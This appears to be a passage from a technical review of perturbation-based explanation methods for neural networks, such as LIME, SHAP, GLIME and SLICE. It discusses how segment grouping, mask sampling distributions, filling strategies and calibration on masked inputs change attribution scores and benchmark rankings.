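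When segments are uneven, the method for turning a segment's score into scores for its points also matters. Suppose one segment has 100 points and a score of 10, and another has 5 points and a score of 5. If every point gets its segment's full score, the points in the long segment rank first. If each segment's score is divided equally among its points, those in the short segment rank first, with 1 each against 0.1. Papadeas and colleagues found that dividing the score usually improved results when segments were uneven and made practically no difference when they were equal. Researchers who compare groups of different sizes could therefore mistake an effect of this choice for an effect of the boundaries.

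In *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026) grouped events into segments meant to be meaningful. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, to predict from the first 30 events whether a loan application would be accepted or cancelled. They cut each sequence wherever one step was followed by an unusual next step, such as when a case moved from checking documents to making an offer. They compared SHAP scores for these segments with scores for single events and for segments from an existing method.

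The faithfulness test replaced the most important events or segments with average values and measured the relative change in the prediction, which should be large. It also replaced the unimportant ones, which should change the prediction little.

| Groups | Predicted accepted: important / unimportant | Predicted cancelled: important / unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 single events | 0.909 / 0.525 | 0.832 / 0.005 |
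| 15 segments, existing method | 1.352 / 0.329 | 0.773 / 0.005 |
| About 6 to 9 process segments | 1.278 / 0.233 | 0.769 / 0.008 |

Segments were less faithful only for predicted cancellations, and the loss was small compared with the variation between cases. For predicted acceptances, segments did better on both measures. Sahatova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using segments gives up some faithfulness for readability.

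However, the comparison may favour the process segments. The test was supposed to replace 40% of each sequence, or 12 events, but it replaced five segments. With only six to nine segments in a sequence, five would usually cover more than half of it, and replacing more events should change the prediction more.

A comparison on a second dataset, of administrative cases from a Dutch municipality, comes closer to holding the number of groups fixed. The process method produced 13 or 14 segments, and the existing method 15. The process segments did slightly better on all four measures, but the differences were again small compared with the variation between cases. The two methods had similar numbers of segments only in this dataset, which was also where the process segments were least meaningful. It had 283 different activities and few regular paths, and the segments didn't reveal any distinct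 phases.

### Separating number, shape and meaning

The best-supported finding is that the number of groups affects agreement between repeated runs. In the document study, agreement fell as the background grid became finer while the text boxes stayed the same. The DSEG-LIME experiments are consistent with this, since stability hardly differed between SAM and conventional algorithms when the number of regions was about the same. None of these experiments separates the effect of the number of groups from the effect of their size, since dividing the same image into more groups makes the average group smaller.

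The shape of the groups also matters when their number stays about the same. With methods that use masks, SLIC did one to three points better than a grid. With gradients, the advantage over squares was larger, but the two effects can't be compared in size because the networks, the number of groups and the scoring methods were all different.

None of these studies has isolated the effect of meaning. Text boxes differ from superpixels in number, size, shape and how much of the page they cover, as well as in meaning. SAM's regions differ from superpixels in shape and size even when their number is the same. Meaning may well matter, especially for finding a small cue such as a printed code, but how much it matters is unknown.

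There is also little direct evidence of how much two explanations of the same input differ when only the grouping changes. Most of the scores above rate each grouping separately. A more direct test would convert both explanations into pixel maps and measure how well they agree, using enough masks to keep sampling error small.

To isolate the effect of matching the boxes to the text, researchers could move the boxes to random places on the page, where they would cut across words and blank space, while keeping their number, sizes and shapes the same. If agreement stayed near 0.93, the match with the text could not be the main reason for it. If the network's reliance on the codes became harder to find, the cause would be the loss of that match.

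## How the choice of random masks changes the result

An explanation can change even when the groups stay the same. One cause is sampling noise, the variation between runs that draw different random masks. Drawing more masks reduces this noise.

Changing the sampling distribution changes the *target* of a LIME run, which is the set of scores LIME would give with unlimited masks. Using more masks brings the result closer to the target, but it doesn't help if the target doesn't measure what we want to know.

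### What LIME's scores settle on

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of masks grows. In the default version for images, the software tosses a fair coin for each superpixel to decide whether to hide it. If all masks count equally, the score of group $i$ settles on

$$w_i=2\big(\mathbb{E}[v(S)\mid i\in S]-\mathbb{E}[v(S)]\big)$$

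The first term is the RISE score, so LIME and RISE rank the groups identically with unlimited masks of this kind. In the four-unit example, the RISE score of unit *a* is 5.5 and the average output is 4. Its LIME score is twice the difference, which is 3.

Garreau and Mardaoui also ran LIME on a simple detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape is lit and 0 otherwise. When the shape was spread over $k$ superpixels, each scored about $1/2^{k-1}$. The score of 3 for unit a follows the same rule, since the effect of 12 needs three units and $12/2^{3-1} = 3$. If the shape covered ten superpixels, each would score about 1/512, even though hiding any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. Using more masks would only make the estimate of 1/512 more precise.

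The proof is little help in deciding how many masks to draw. The number it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of groups and, at the default settings, includes a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that this guarantee is poor. In their experiment, five runs of only 1,000 masks each came close to the predicted values. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives the corresponding values for explanations of an attention-based text model.

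### A different target with the same groups

Suppose each mask shows each unit of the four-unit example independently with probability $p$. The linear fit scores each unit by the average amount it adds to the output, which we can calculate directly from the invented function. Unit a adds 12 when b and c are both visible, which happens with probability $p^2$, so its score is $12p^2$. Unit d always adds 5, so its score is 5.

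| Chance of showing each unit | Score of a | Score of d | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 9.72 | 5 | 0.90 |

The order of a and d flips near $p=0.65$, with no regrouping and no noise. For any network, the score under such masks is

$$w_i=\sum_{T\ni i}p^{|T|-1}\,I(T)$$

*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) solves this kind of fit in game-theoretic terms. The Shapley value divides each interaction by $|T|$ instead of multiplying it by $p^{|T|-1}$. The average of $p^{|T|-1}$ over all $p$ from 0 to 1 is $1/|T|$, so a Shapley value is an average over every level of hiding. For a, this average is 4.

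All of these scores are correct. With $p$ near 1, the score of a approaches 12, the drop in the output when only a is hidden. With $p$ near 0, it approaches 0, the amount a adds on its own. Masks that show most of the text are therefore better for testing whether a word was essential to a classification, and masks that hide most of it are better for testing whether the word would have been enough by itself.

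A good fit doesn't show which target to use. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accepts LIME's scores as explanations only if the surrogate approximates the network well. That rule is sensible for predicting the network's outputs, but in the table, the fits at 0.1 and 0.9 are both good and rank a and d in opposite orders. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) makes the point more generally with a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method is best for every way of changing the input. Explanations fitted to different sets of changes can each be accurate and still disagree.

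Some experimental evidence suggests that the target matters in real networks. Pihlgren and Främling got a large gain in SRG by switching from hiding one group at a time to using thousands of random masks. Hiding one group at a time involves no random draws, so the gain can't have come from less noise.

The dependence on $p$ can also help detect interactions. The score of d is the same in every row because d takes part in no interaction. If a group's score changes between $p=0.5$ and $p=0.9$ by more than the noise, the group must belong to at least one interaction.

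### How LIME's distance weighting changes the target

The purpose of LIME's distance weighting is to describe the network's behaviour near the full input. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show what this weighting does when LIME measures closeness by straight-line distance. Each further hidden group multiplies a mask's weight by $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. Fair coin tosses with these weights have the same target as unweighted masks that show each group with probability

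$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

Choosing the width $\sigma$ therefore sets $p$. At $\sigma=5$, $p$ is 0.51 and unit a scores 3.1, below d. At $\sigma=1$, $p$ is 0.73 and a scores 6.4, above d. Changing the width can reverse the ranking of a and d, even though a user may think of it as a technical setting.

The weighting also creates noise, because fair coin flips rarely produce masks with substantial weight. At $\sigma=0.25$, each hidden group cuts a mask's weight by a factor of about nine million. With 20 groups, a mask that hides half of them has a weight of roughly 10⁻⁷⁰, and only about one mask in 50,000 hides fewer than two groups. Nearly every query therefore uses a masked input that has almost no influence on the fit.

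This becomes worse because LIME's software minimizes the surrogate's errors plus a *regularization* penalty, a constant times the sum of the squared scores, which keeps the scores from becoming too large. The penalty normally matters little next to the errors on a thousand masks. But when the masks' weights are close to zero, the errors hardly count, and the total is smallest when every score is close to zero. The small differences that remain come from the few masks that happened to hide the fewest groups. Each run draws different masks, so the rankings disagree.

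GLIME addresses this by drawing the masks with probability $p$ and giving them all equal weight. Every query then contributes fully, so the penalty's influence fades after far fewer masks. This version, GLIME-Binomial, leaves the target unchanged apart from an adjustment to the strength of the penalty, so it only reduces noise.

Tan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of masks each method needs, and LIME's limit is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of groups. LIME might need far fewer masks than its limit, so the experiments are better evidence that it converges slowly.

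### GLIME's results

Tan and colleagues explained the predictions of ResNet-18 and a small Swin Transformer on one photograph from each of 100 ImageNet categories. They ran each method with ten random seeds and compared the 20 top-scoring superpixels from each pair of runs. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either.

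At $\sigma=0.25$, LIME's index was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks. If an image had 40 superpixels, two random lists of 20 would score about 0.33. LIME's R squared was also close to zero at this $\sigma$. Removing the distance weights made LIME much more stable, while removing only the penalty helped a little. GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 masks.

GLIME-Binomial's agreement depended heavily on the width. The second column of the table follows from the formula for $p$, and the others are measurements.

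| Width σ | Chance of hiding each superpixel | Agreement, 128 masks | Agreement, 1,024 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first row means very little, because runs that test almost nothing can easily agree. By the formula, 1,024 masks over 40 superpixels would most likely hide nothing, so the network would process the same untouched image 1,024 times. Garreau and Mardaoui's version of the weight has an extra factor of two in the exponent, but even then the masks would hide a superpixel only about 14 times in total, too few to test all 40 once.

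Random masks are also unnecessary at this width, where LIME fails worst. A much simpler method, hiding each group alone and measuring the drop in output, gives nearly the same values as the target. It takes 41 queries for 40 groups and has no sampling noise.

The diagnosis may not apply to many ordinary uses of LIME either. Tan and colleagues set the software to use straight-line distance. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the default for images as cosine distance, which depends on the share of groups hidden, not their number. With that distance and the same width of 0.25, a mask that hides half of the groups has a weight of about 0.5, so nearly all masks count and the target stays close to the one for fair coins. The default settings therefore avoid most of the noise, but the explanations they produce describe the network's behaviour on half-hidden images.

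Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the pixels instead of hiding any. Its agreement at 1,024 masks was between 0.910 and 0.915 at every width. This high agreement doesn't make it a better estimate of what LIME measures, because its result is close to an averaged gradient, which is a different quantity.

### SLICE

A superpixel can count for a category in one run and against it in the next, which confuses readers. *SLICE*, by Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, starts from this problem and changes two steps of LIME.

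The first change removes superpixels whose weight has an uncertain sign. SLICE refits the surrogate 10,000 times on resamples of the masks and outputs it already has, and finds the superpixels whose weight changes sign between fits. It stops hiding those superpixels, leaves them out of the explanation, and repeats the check on the rest. The second change replaces hidden superpixels with a blurred copy instead of black. SLICE uses the blur strength that gives the surrogate the best fit, adjusted for the number of superpixels.

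Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 50 images from each of two datasets, running it 20 times on each image with both Inception V3 and ResNet-50. Their consistency score, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplies a measure of how rarely the signs flip across runs by a measure of how similar the rankings are. Their settings imply that the ranking measure puts about 89% of its weight on the top superpixel. SLICE scored significantly higher than LIME in all four combinations of dataset and network.

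Part of this improvement is automatic, since a method that deletes every superpixel with an unstable sign will have few sign flips left. Which superpixels it deletes also depends on the number of masks. A superpixel with a small but real effect may flip sign with 500 masks but not with 5,000.

When Bora and colleagues tested the two changes separately, the blur alone did almost as well as the full method, and the deletions alone did worse. Most of the gain thus came from the blur, which alters the target because a blurred superpixel still shows the network some of its content. SLICE also did better than LIME on the insertion and deletion metrics, but the median differences were only 0.002 to 0.01.

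SLICE took about 89 seconds per image on Inception V3, compared with 19 for LIME. Running LIME for as long as SLICE, with more masks, would cut its noise roughly in half without changing the quantity it estimates.

### Early studies of samples that spread too widely

Researchers noticed problems with LIME's target soon after its release, mainly on tabular data, where LIME creates new rows with randomly changed values instead of hiding groups. The early experiments used small models unlike current ones, so they are mostly of historical interest.

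Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The boundary between the classes curves, so its direction varies from place to place. LIME drew similar lines for three points in quite different places, and the lines followed the overall trend of the data more than the nearby boundary. LIME had sampled from the whole dataset, and giving nearby samples more weight wasn't enough to correct for this.

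Laugel and colleagues' method finds the closest point where the prediction changes and samples around it. They measured how well each surrogate matched the model's decisions near the input, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On four real datasets, LIME scored 0.64 to 0.86 and their method scored 0.79 to 0.98. Narrowing LIME's weighting changed its scores by at most 0.03, and on one dataset lowered them.

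Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built a dataset where they knew which features determined each label. A decision tree used three features to divide the data into six regions, and each region had its own three features that determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on a point from each region. LIME mostly selected the features that divided the data, and in several regions it missed the ones that determined the label there. When they made the sampling ten times narrower for one of those points, LIME selected the right three.

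*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives LIME's exact scores for linear functions. The scores are proportional to the function's gradient, which is reassuring, but poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss an important feature completely.

### More groups need more masks

The effect of the number of groups on sampling noise also appears in a study of galaxies. Ortiz and Boquien (2025), in *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct galaxy spectra, which record how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength. A spectrum that the network reconstructs badly gets a high anomaly score. They used LIME to find which wavelengths were responsible for the score, with segments of the spectrum as groups. They dimmed segments by 10% instead of blanking them.

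They explained a spectrum with 77 equal segments and three numbers of masks:

- With 100 masks, not many more than the 78 numbers the surrogate has to estimate, the scores were noisy and unreliable.
- With 1,000 masks, a pattern began to appear, with some noise left between the main features.
- With 5,000 masks, the scores looked stable and matched the unusual parts of the spectrum.

Ortiz and Boquien also varied the number of segments while keeping 5,000 masks. Eleven segments spread the scores over broad regions and hid individual features, while 943 segments gave noisy scores. They suggest that very small segments can't capture meaningful variation. But 943 segments leave only about five masks per segment, compared with 65 for 77 segments. More masks might have reduced the noise, and an experiment that increased both numbers could have tested this. They judged all of these results by eye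 on example spectra, so the numbers are a rough guide at best.

The sampling distribution affects the noise as well. The variance of the error in a weight was about $4s^2/N$ for fair coins. For other values of $p$, it is roughly

$$\frac{s^2}{N\,p(1-p)}$$

If the surrogate's typical error $s$ stays the same, reaching the same precision takes about 25 times as many queries with masks that hide each group only 1% of the time as with masks that hide it half the time. Someone who wants to know how the network behaves near the full input may have to use more queries or hide the groups one at a time.

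### How to measure the noise

Repeating the explanation with new random masks, while keeping the network, input, groups and filling fixed, measures sampling noise directly. The standard deviation of a group's score across runs measures the noise in a single run. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of the average, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of that average. Resampling the masks of one run, as SLICE does, gives a similar estimate without new queries.

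Many papers report agreement between rankings instead. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares superpixel rankings from ten runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels fixed. Kendall's W is 1 if all rankings are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.889 for LIME, and 0.852 and 0.723 for two variants that fill hidden regions with realistic content. These figures cover only the ten superpixels with the largest average scores, which are the easiest to rank consistently.

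Agreement between rankings can understate or overstate how reliable an explanation is. If many groups have nearly equal scores, tiny errors will reorder them and agreement will look poor, although nothing important has changed. If a few groups dominate, agreement on the top ones can be high while the rest of the ranking is mostly noise. Confidence intervals for each score avoid both problems because they show which differences are larger than the noise.

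But an interval describes only how far a score may be from its target, and the target depends on how the masks are drawn. In the four-unit example, 1,000 fair-coin masks give a score of 3.0 ± 0.4 for a and 5.0 ± 0.4 for d, which puts d clearly ahead. If the 1,000 masks instead show each unit 90% of the time, a scores 9.7 ± 0.8 and is clearly ahead of d, which still scores 5.0 ± 0.4. Using 100,000 masks would make all four intervals ten times narrower, but the two rankings would still contradict each other.

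## What the model does when a group is hidden

The four-unit example specified the output for every partly hidden input. With a real image network, that output depends partly on how the network responds to whatever replaces the hidden part.

Hiding part of something in an image can make a network more confident that it is there. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) describe a network that gave an overhead image a probability of 0.90 for "agricultural land". Covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised the probability to 0.99. Subtracting the new probability from the original gives the covered farmland a score of −0.09, as if it were evidence against farmland. Klotz and colleagues point out that a single patch covers only part of a large field, so the network may still recognize the field from the rest. That could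 explain why the probability did not fall, but not why it rose.

### What each filling measures

The filling matters even in a model with no interactions. *Back to the Baseline* uses a linear model, whose output is a constant plus each pixel's brightness $x_i$ times a weight $w_i$. Replacing a pixel with black (brightness zero) lowers the output by $w_ix_i$. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average.

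Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a brightness of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9. With black, the changes are 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. With noise, they are 1.5 and 0.5, so the first one does. Both results are correct, but they measure different things:

- Black, or any other fixed colour, measures how the output would differ if the region had that colour. A region that already has it gets a score of zero.
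- The region's own average colour removes its texture but keeps its overall colour and outline.
- A blur mainly measures the effect of fine detail, because large shapes remain visible.
- A patch from another photograph measures the effect of putting unrelated content in the same place.
- Inpainting compares the region with what a second program considers likely, given the surroundings.

These differences can reverse an explanation. For example, shuffling pixels instead of averaging them changed which parts of a radar image seemed to support a flood prediction.

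Some data have a natural value to fill in for hidden inputs. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tests networks on maps of silicon wafers, where zero already means background. But when the deletion test used a blur instead of zeros, one network fell from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. Klotz and colleagues note that in thermal images, by contrast, zero has no physical meaning.

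Images in other datasets are made of separate layers, so researchers can swap the whole background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this with Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. Its main test always swaps in the opposite kind of background, while an alternative test draws from all backgrounds. If half of the backgrounds show water, the alternative will often replace water with water, so the measured effect should be smaller for the same network.

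Ordinary photographs have no such layers. *Inpainting Insights* tested LIME on a photograph that the network had labelled "band-aid". LIME ranked the band-aid as the most important region with inpainting, but not with any of eight simple fillings. Simple fillings can fail when their colour is close to the original or when the region's outline reveals what was there. The researchers chose this image because LIME's default had failed on it, so the result doesn't show how often simple fillings fail.

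### The dispute over what absence means

Researchers disagree about whether the values that replace a hidden group should fit the visible part of the input. *Marginal* removal ignores the visible part and uses fixed values or random draws from the data. *Conditional* removal draws only values that are plausible given what is still visible.

Suppose a bank records whether each applicant owns a home and whether they pay property tax. In its data, half of the applicants do both and the other half do neither. Model A returns 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, without using the tax record. Model B does the same, except that it returns 5 for a homeowner who pays no property tax. No such applicant exists, so the two models agree on all real cases.

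For an applicant with both, each model returns 1. The average output is 0.5, so the two Shapley values must add up to 0.5.

| Model | Marginal: home | Marginal: tax | Conditional: home | Conditional: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 1.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When only the home is visible, marginal removal fills in "no property tax" half the time. This creates an applicant who can't exist, for whom Model B returns 5 instead of 1, so the average output is 3. Revealing the tax record lowers the output to 1, so tax gets a negative score entirely because of the impossible applicant.

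Conditional removal never creates this applicant. But the tax record reveals whether someone owns a home, so the record gets half the credit in model A, even though model A never uses it. Conditional scores also can't distinguish the two models, because the scores depend only on outputs for realistic inputs, and the models give the same outputs for those.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this choice a catch-22. They object to marginal removal because a model has learned little about combinations absent from its training data. In their example, a model has three features, and the third is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third will almost always produce an impossible combination, and the model's output for it may have little to do with the prediction being explained.

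They object to conditional removal for two reasons. First, it requires knowing how the hidden features depend on the visible ones for all $2^d$ sets of visible features, which means building further models of the data. Second, exact copies of a feature split its credit, so a fairness audit that lists a sensitive feature and its copy will give different scores from one that lists only the sensitive feature, even if the model's predictions are the same.

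Some researchers want to give credit to features that a model doesn't use directly, because this can reveal that the model relies on a stand-in for a sensitive feature. Others find such credit paradoxical. Kumar and colleagues discuss a compromise that uses causal knowledge to give causes credit before their effects, but the scores then depend on how much the user knows about the causes.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, says that marginal values can be misleading when features depend strongly on each other. But Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model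 or the data. They tested both approaches on credit risk and biological discovery, and a different one worked better in each.

Marginal removal seems better for finding out what a model uses, since it correctly gives tax a score of zero in model A. But the scores for model B show that a result can be true of the model and still irrelevant to every real applicant. A model can behave differently on masked inputs than on ordinary ones, so explanations may mislead an auditor.

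The same dispute arises with images. Filling the hidden region with a fixed colour or a patch from another photograph is a marginal method, while inpainting is roughly conditional. If an inpainting program redraws a dog's head from its visible body, hiding the head will barely lower the model's output. The body then gets some of the credit for the head's effect on the output.

### The R-OMS score

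Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to measure which ways of hiding superpixels give reliable outputs. They used five fillings:

- the average colour of the whole dataset
- a patch from a random training image
- a single colour drawn from the image itself
- simple inpainting based on the surrounding pixels, using the software library cv2
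- inpainting by a diffusion model, a much larger program that generates realistic images.

Their reliability measure is the *reference-out-of-model-scope* (R-OMS) score. They hide superpixels in random order until the whole image is hidden, and average the network's probability for its original answer over these steps. They treat a high score as a sign that the masked images are reliable.

The filling had the largest effect of the four choices tested, with a typical spread in R-OMS of 0.188. The number of superpixels came next at 0.074, followed by the network at 0.055 and the shape of the superpixels at 0.037. Diffusion inpainting consistently had the highest scores. Patches from other photographs scored low despite being natural images, probably because they don't match the rest of the picture.

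The scores also depended on how the network was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50. The version trained on heavily altered images stayed confident when flat colour covered much of the picture, but the standard version did not. People therefore can't tell by eye whether a masked image will disrupt a network's predictions.

However, a high R-OMS score can also mean that the filling failed to hide anything. A filling that left every image unchanged would get the highest possible score. This problem can occur with realistic inpainting. In *Inpainting Insights*, a program called LaMa was supposed to remove three rose hips, but the superpixels left slivers of them visible at the edges, and LaMa used these to redraw the fruit. Widening the hidden area removed the rose hips. In other examples, hiding eight extra pixels around the edge was enough to make the network's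 confidence drop sharply.

*Back to the Baseline* therefore measures separately how much information a filling removes and how far the resulting image is from the training data. Among the usual fillings, those that removed more information also produced images further from the training data. Inpainting doesn't avoid this trade-off. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, an inpainting program will fill hidden snow with more snow, and may fill a hidden dog with snow too. The network's output for "husky" could then stay high whichever region is hidden.

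Inpainting does not always make masked images more realistic either. *Inpainting Insights* used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the internal features a network computes for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. Masked images had a distance of 6.7 from real ones when LaMa filled the hidden superpixels, 30.5 when each was filled with its average colour, and 56.5 when they were filled by DeepFill, an older inpainting program. But the real images were the originals of the masked ones, so redrawing hidden objects would also have lowered LaMa's distance.

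### Larger groups leave larger holes

Dividing a standard image into 25 superpixels gives groups of about 2,000 pixels each, while dividing it into 5,000 gives groups of about ten. An inpainting program can easily fill in ten hidden pixels because their neighbours nearly determine them, but to fill in 2,000 it has to invent part of the scene.

Blücher and colleagues found that inpainting was more reliable with small superpixels. Flat colours and patches from other photographs were more reliable with larger superpixels when the same share of the image was hidden. Many small patches can form a pattern that resembles something else, such as a checkerboard.

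Shape had a similar effect. Object outlines from SAM raised the R-OMS scores of the simple fillings, probably because the network can still recognise a dog from a grey patch with its outline. The outlines lowered the scores of inpainting, which fitted whole objects poorly into their surroundings. Blücher and colleagues conclude that SAM generally doesn't make masked images reliable enough to justify the extra computation.

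Grouping and removal therefore can't be judged separately. If a study compares whole objects with small superpixels using only inpainting, the results may favour the superpixels because their gaps are easier to fill. Using only flat colour may favour the objects instead, because their outlines leak information. Researchers would need to test every grouping with several fillings to separate the two effects.

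### Contradictory rankings and SRG

Blücher and colleagues also studied how the filling affects tests of explanations. They combined the five fillings with four superpixel counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two versions of ResNet-50, giving 40 test setups. They used each setup to rank several standard attribution methods on 100 photographs.

Hiding the most important parts first produced 17 different rankings, and hiding the least important first produced 23. The rankings of integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, contradicted each other sharply. When patches from other photographs replaced the hidden parts, it ranked first of three methods if the most important parts were hidden first, but last if the least important were. With diffusion inpainting, these two results were reversed. Researchers who wanted to promote a method could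 therefore choose a test in which it ranks first.

R-OMS explains part of this disagreement. Let $R$ be the R-OMS score, $M$ the average output when the most important parts are hidden first, and $L$ the average when the least important are. A random ranking scores $R$ on both tests, so the gains over a random ranking are

$$R-M\qquad\text{and}\qquad L-R$$

Outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the first gain can't exceed $R$ and the second can't exceed $1-R$. If a filling quickly lowers the network's confidence, $R$ is low and the first test can do little to separate good explanations from bad ones. If the filling preserves confidence, $R$ is high and the second test has the same problem. The experiments fit this account. As $R$ rose, the differences between attribution methods grew in the first test (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank in the second (−0.92).

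When the two gains are added, $R$ cancels out and leaves $L-M$, the SRG, whose upper limit is 1 for every filling. The 40 set-ups produced only 7 different rankings by SRG, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

SRG does not fully separate the test from the choice of filling, although Blücher and colleagues conclude that it does. The limit of 1 is not always reachable, because if a filling changes nothing, $L$ and $M$ are equal and every explanation has an SRG of 0. In *Back to the Baseline*, the SRG rankings did change with the filling. The paper attributes the difference between the two studies to Blücher and colleagues' choice of fillings, which removed relatively little information. SRG does seem to reduce disagreement among such fillings.

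An explanation also scores higher when the test fills in hidden groups the same way as the method that produced it. In a final comparison that used simple inpainting, Shapley values computed with that inpainting had an SRG of 0.47, while those computed with the average colour had 0.40. Both beat the best method that doesn't hide anything, which scored 0.35.

### Poor calibration on masked inputs

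Masked images can also distort scores by making a network overconfident or underconfident. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

Suppose a network gives its answers a probability of 99% on full images and is right 99% of the time. With a group hidden, it gives them a probability of 95% but is right only 70% of the time. The drop in probability suggests that the group contributes 4 percentage points, but hiding it lowers accuracy by 29 points.

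Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, derive a general formula for this effect. They measure the predictive power of a set of features $S$ by how much the network's average loss (its penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability) falls when $S$ is visible, compared with hiding everything. They prove that

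$$\text{power}(S)=\text{baseline bias}+\text{information}(S)-\text{calibration error}(S)$$

The information term measures how much the network's output on $S$ reveals about the correct answer. The baseline bias comes from the output on a fully hidden input and is the same for every $S$, so it doesn't affect comparisons between sets. The calibration error can differ between sets, so it can make an informative set look less useful than it is.

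This result applies to averages over a whole dataset. For a single explanation, Decker and colleagues prove only that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared error in the scores is at most twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 4.9, but the squared error cannot exceed 4 because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better calibration improves any particular explanation, and evidence for that has to come from experiments.

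Their correction, ReCalX, divides the network's raw class scores $z_k$ by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T_b)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T_b)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Standard temperature scaling uses one temperature, fitted on ordinary inputs. ReCalX fits a separate temperature $T_b$ for each range of masking, such as 10% to 20% hidden. Decker and colleagues used 200 validation examples, with ten masked versions of each for every range.

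The table shows the largest calibration error at any level of masking on ImageNet photographs, with zeros as the filling.

| Network | No correction | Standard temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Correcting a network on ordinary images isn't enough, and it made the Vision Transformer worse. ReCalX reduced the largest error by 80% to 97% for the image networks, whether the hidden group was replaced with zeros or a blur. On tabular data, the reduction ranged from 7% to 92%.

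The gains for explanations were smaller. Explanations changed less when Decker and colleagues made tiny changes to the input. On ResNet-50, LIME's average sensitivity fell from 1.35 to 1.19. They also removed the features that ranked highest across a dataset and retrained the network. On electricity data, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. But this test measures which features a retrained network needs, and the original network might have relied on others.

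ReCalX adds only milliseconds per explanation once the temperatures are fitted. It never changes which class has the highest probability for a given masked input. This keeps the recalibrated network close to the original, but it means ReCalX can't correct the prediction when masking makes the network choose the wrong class.

### What the remedies cost

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a Vision Transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas, even though the tumour was still visible. They call this kind of shift towards certain classes *missingness bias*.

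Their correction, MCal, applies a matrix and a set of constants to the network's raw class scores, both trained to make the answer on a masked input match the network's answer on the full input. Unlike ReCalX, MCal can change the predicted class, for example from "healthy" back to "tumour". It reduced missingness bias in medical images, text and tables, often more than retraining did. It also improved LIME and SHAP rankings for the brain scans on a standard test.

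However, their measure of bias compares only how often the model predicts each class on masked and full inputs. A network that guessed at random on masked inputs would have no bias by this measure if it predicted each class as often as it did on full inputs. Sridhar and colleagues also report that MCal improved accuracy even on unmasked inputs, so the corrected model must sometimes give different answers from the original.

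Training a network on masked inputs changes it more. Retraining almost eliminated the bias on the brain scans. But as with Sum-of-Parts, the explanations describe the new network, not the original.

Filling a hidden region with realistic content leaves the network unchanged but adds a second model's assumptions about what belongs there. A low score might mean that the network doesn't use the region, or that the inpainting model restored the same evidence. Inspecting some of the filled images can help distinguish these cases, though subtle evidence may be hard to see.

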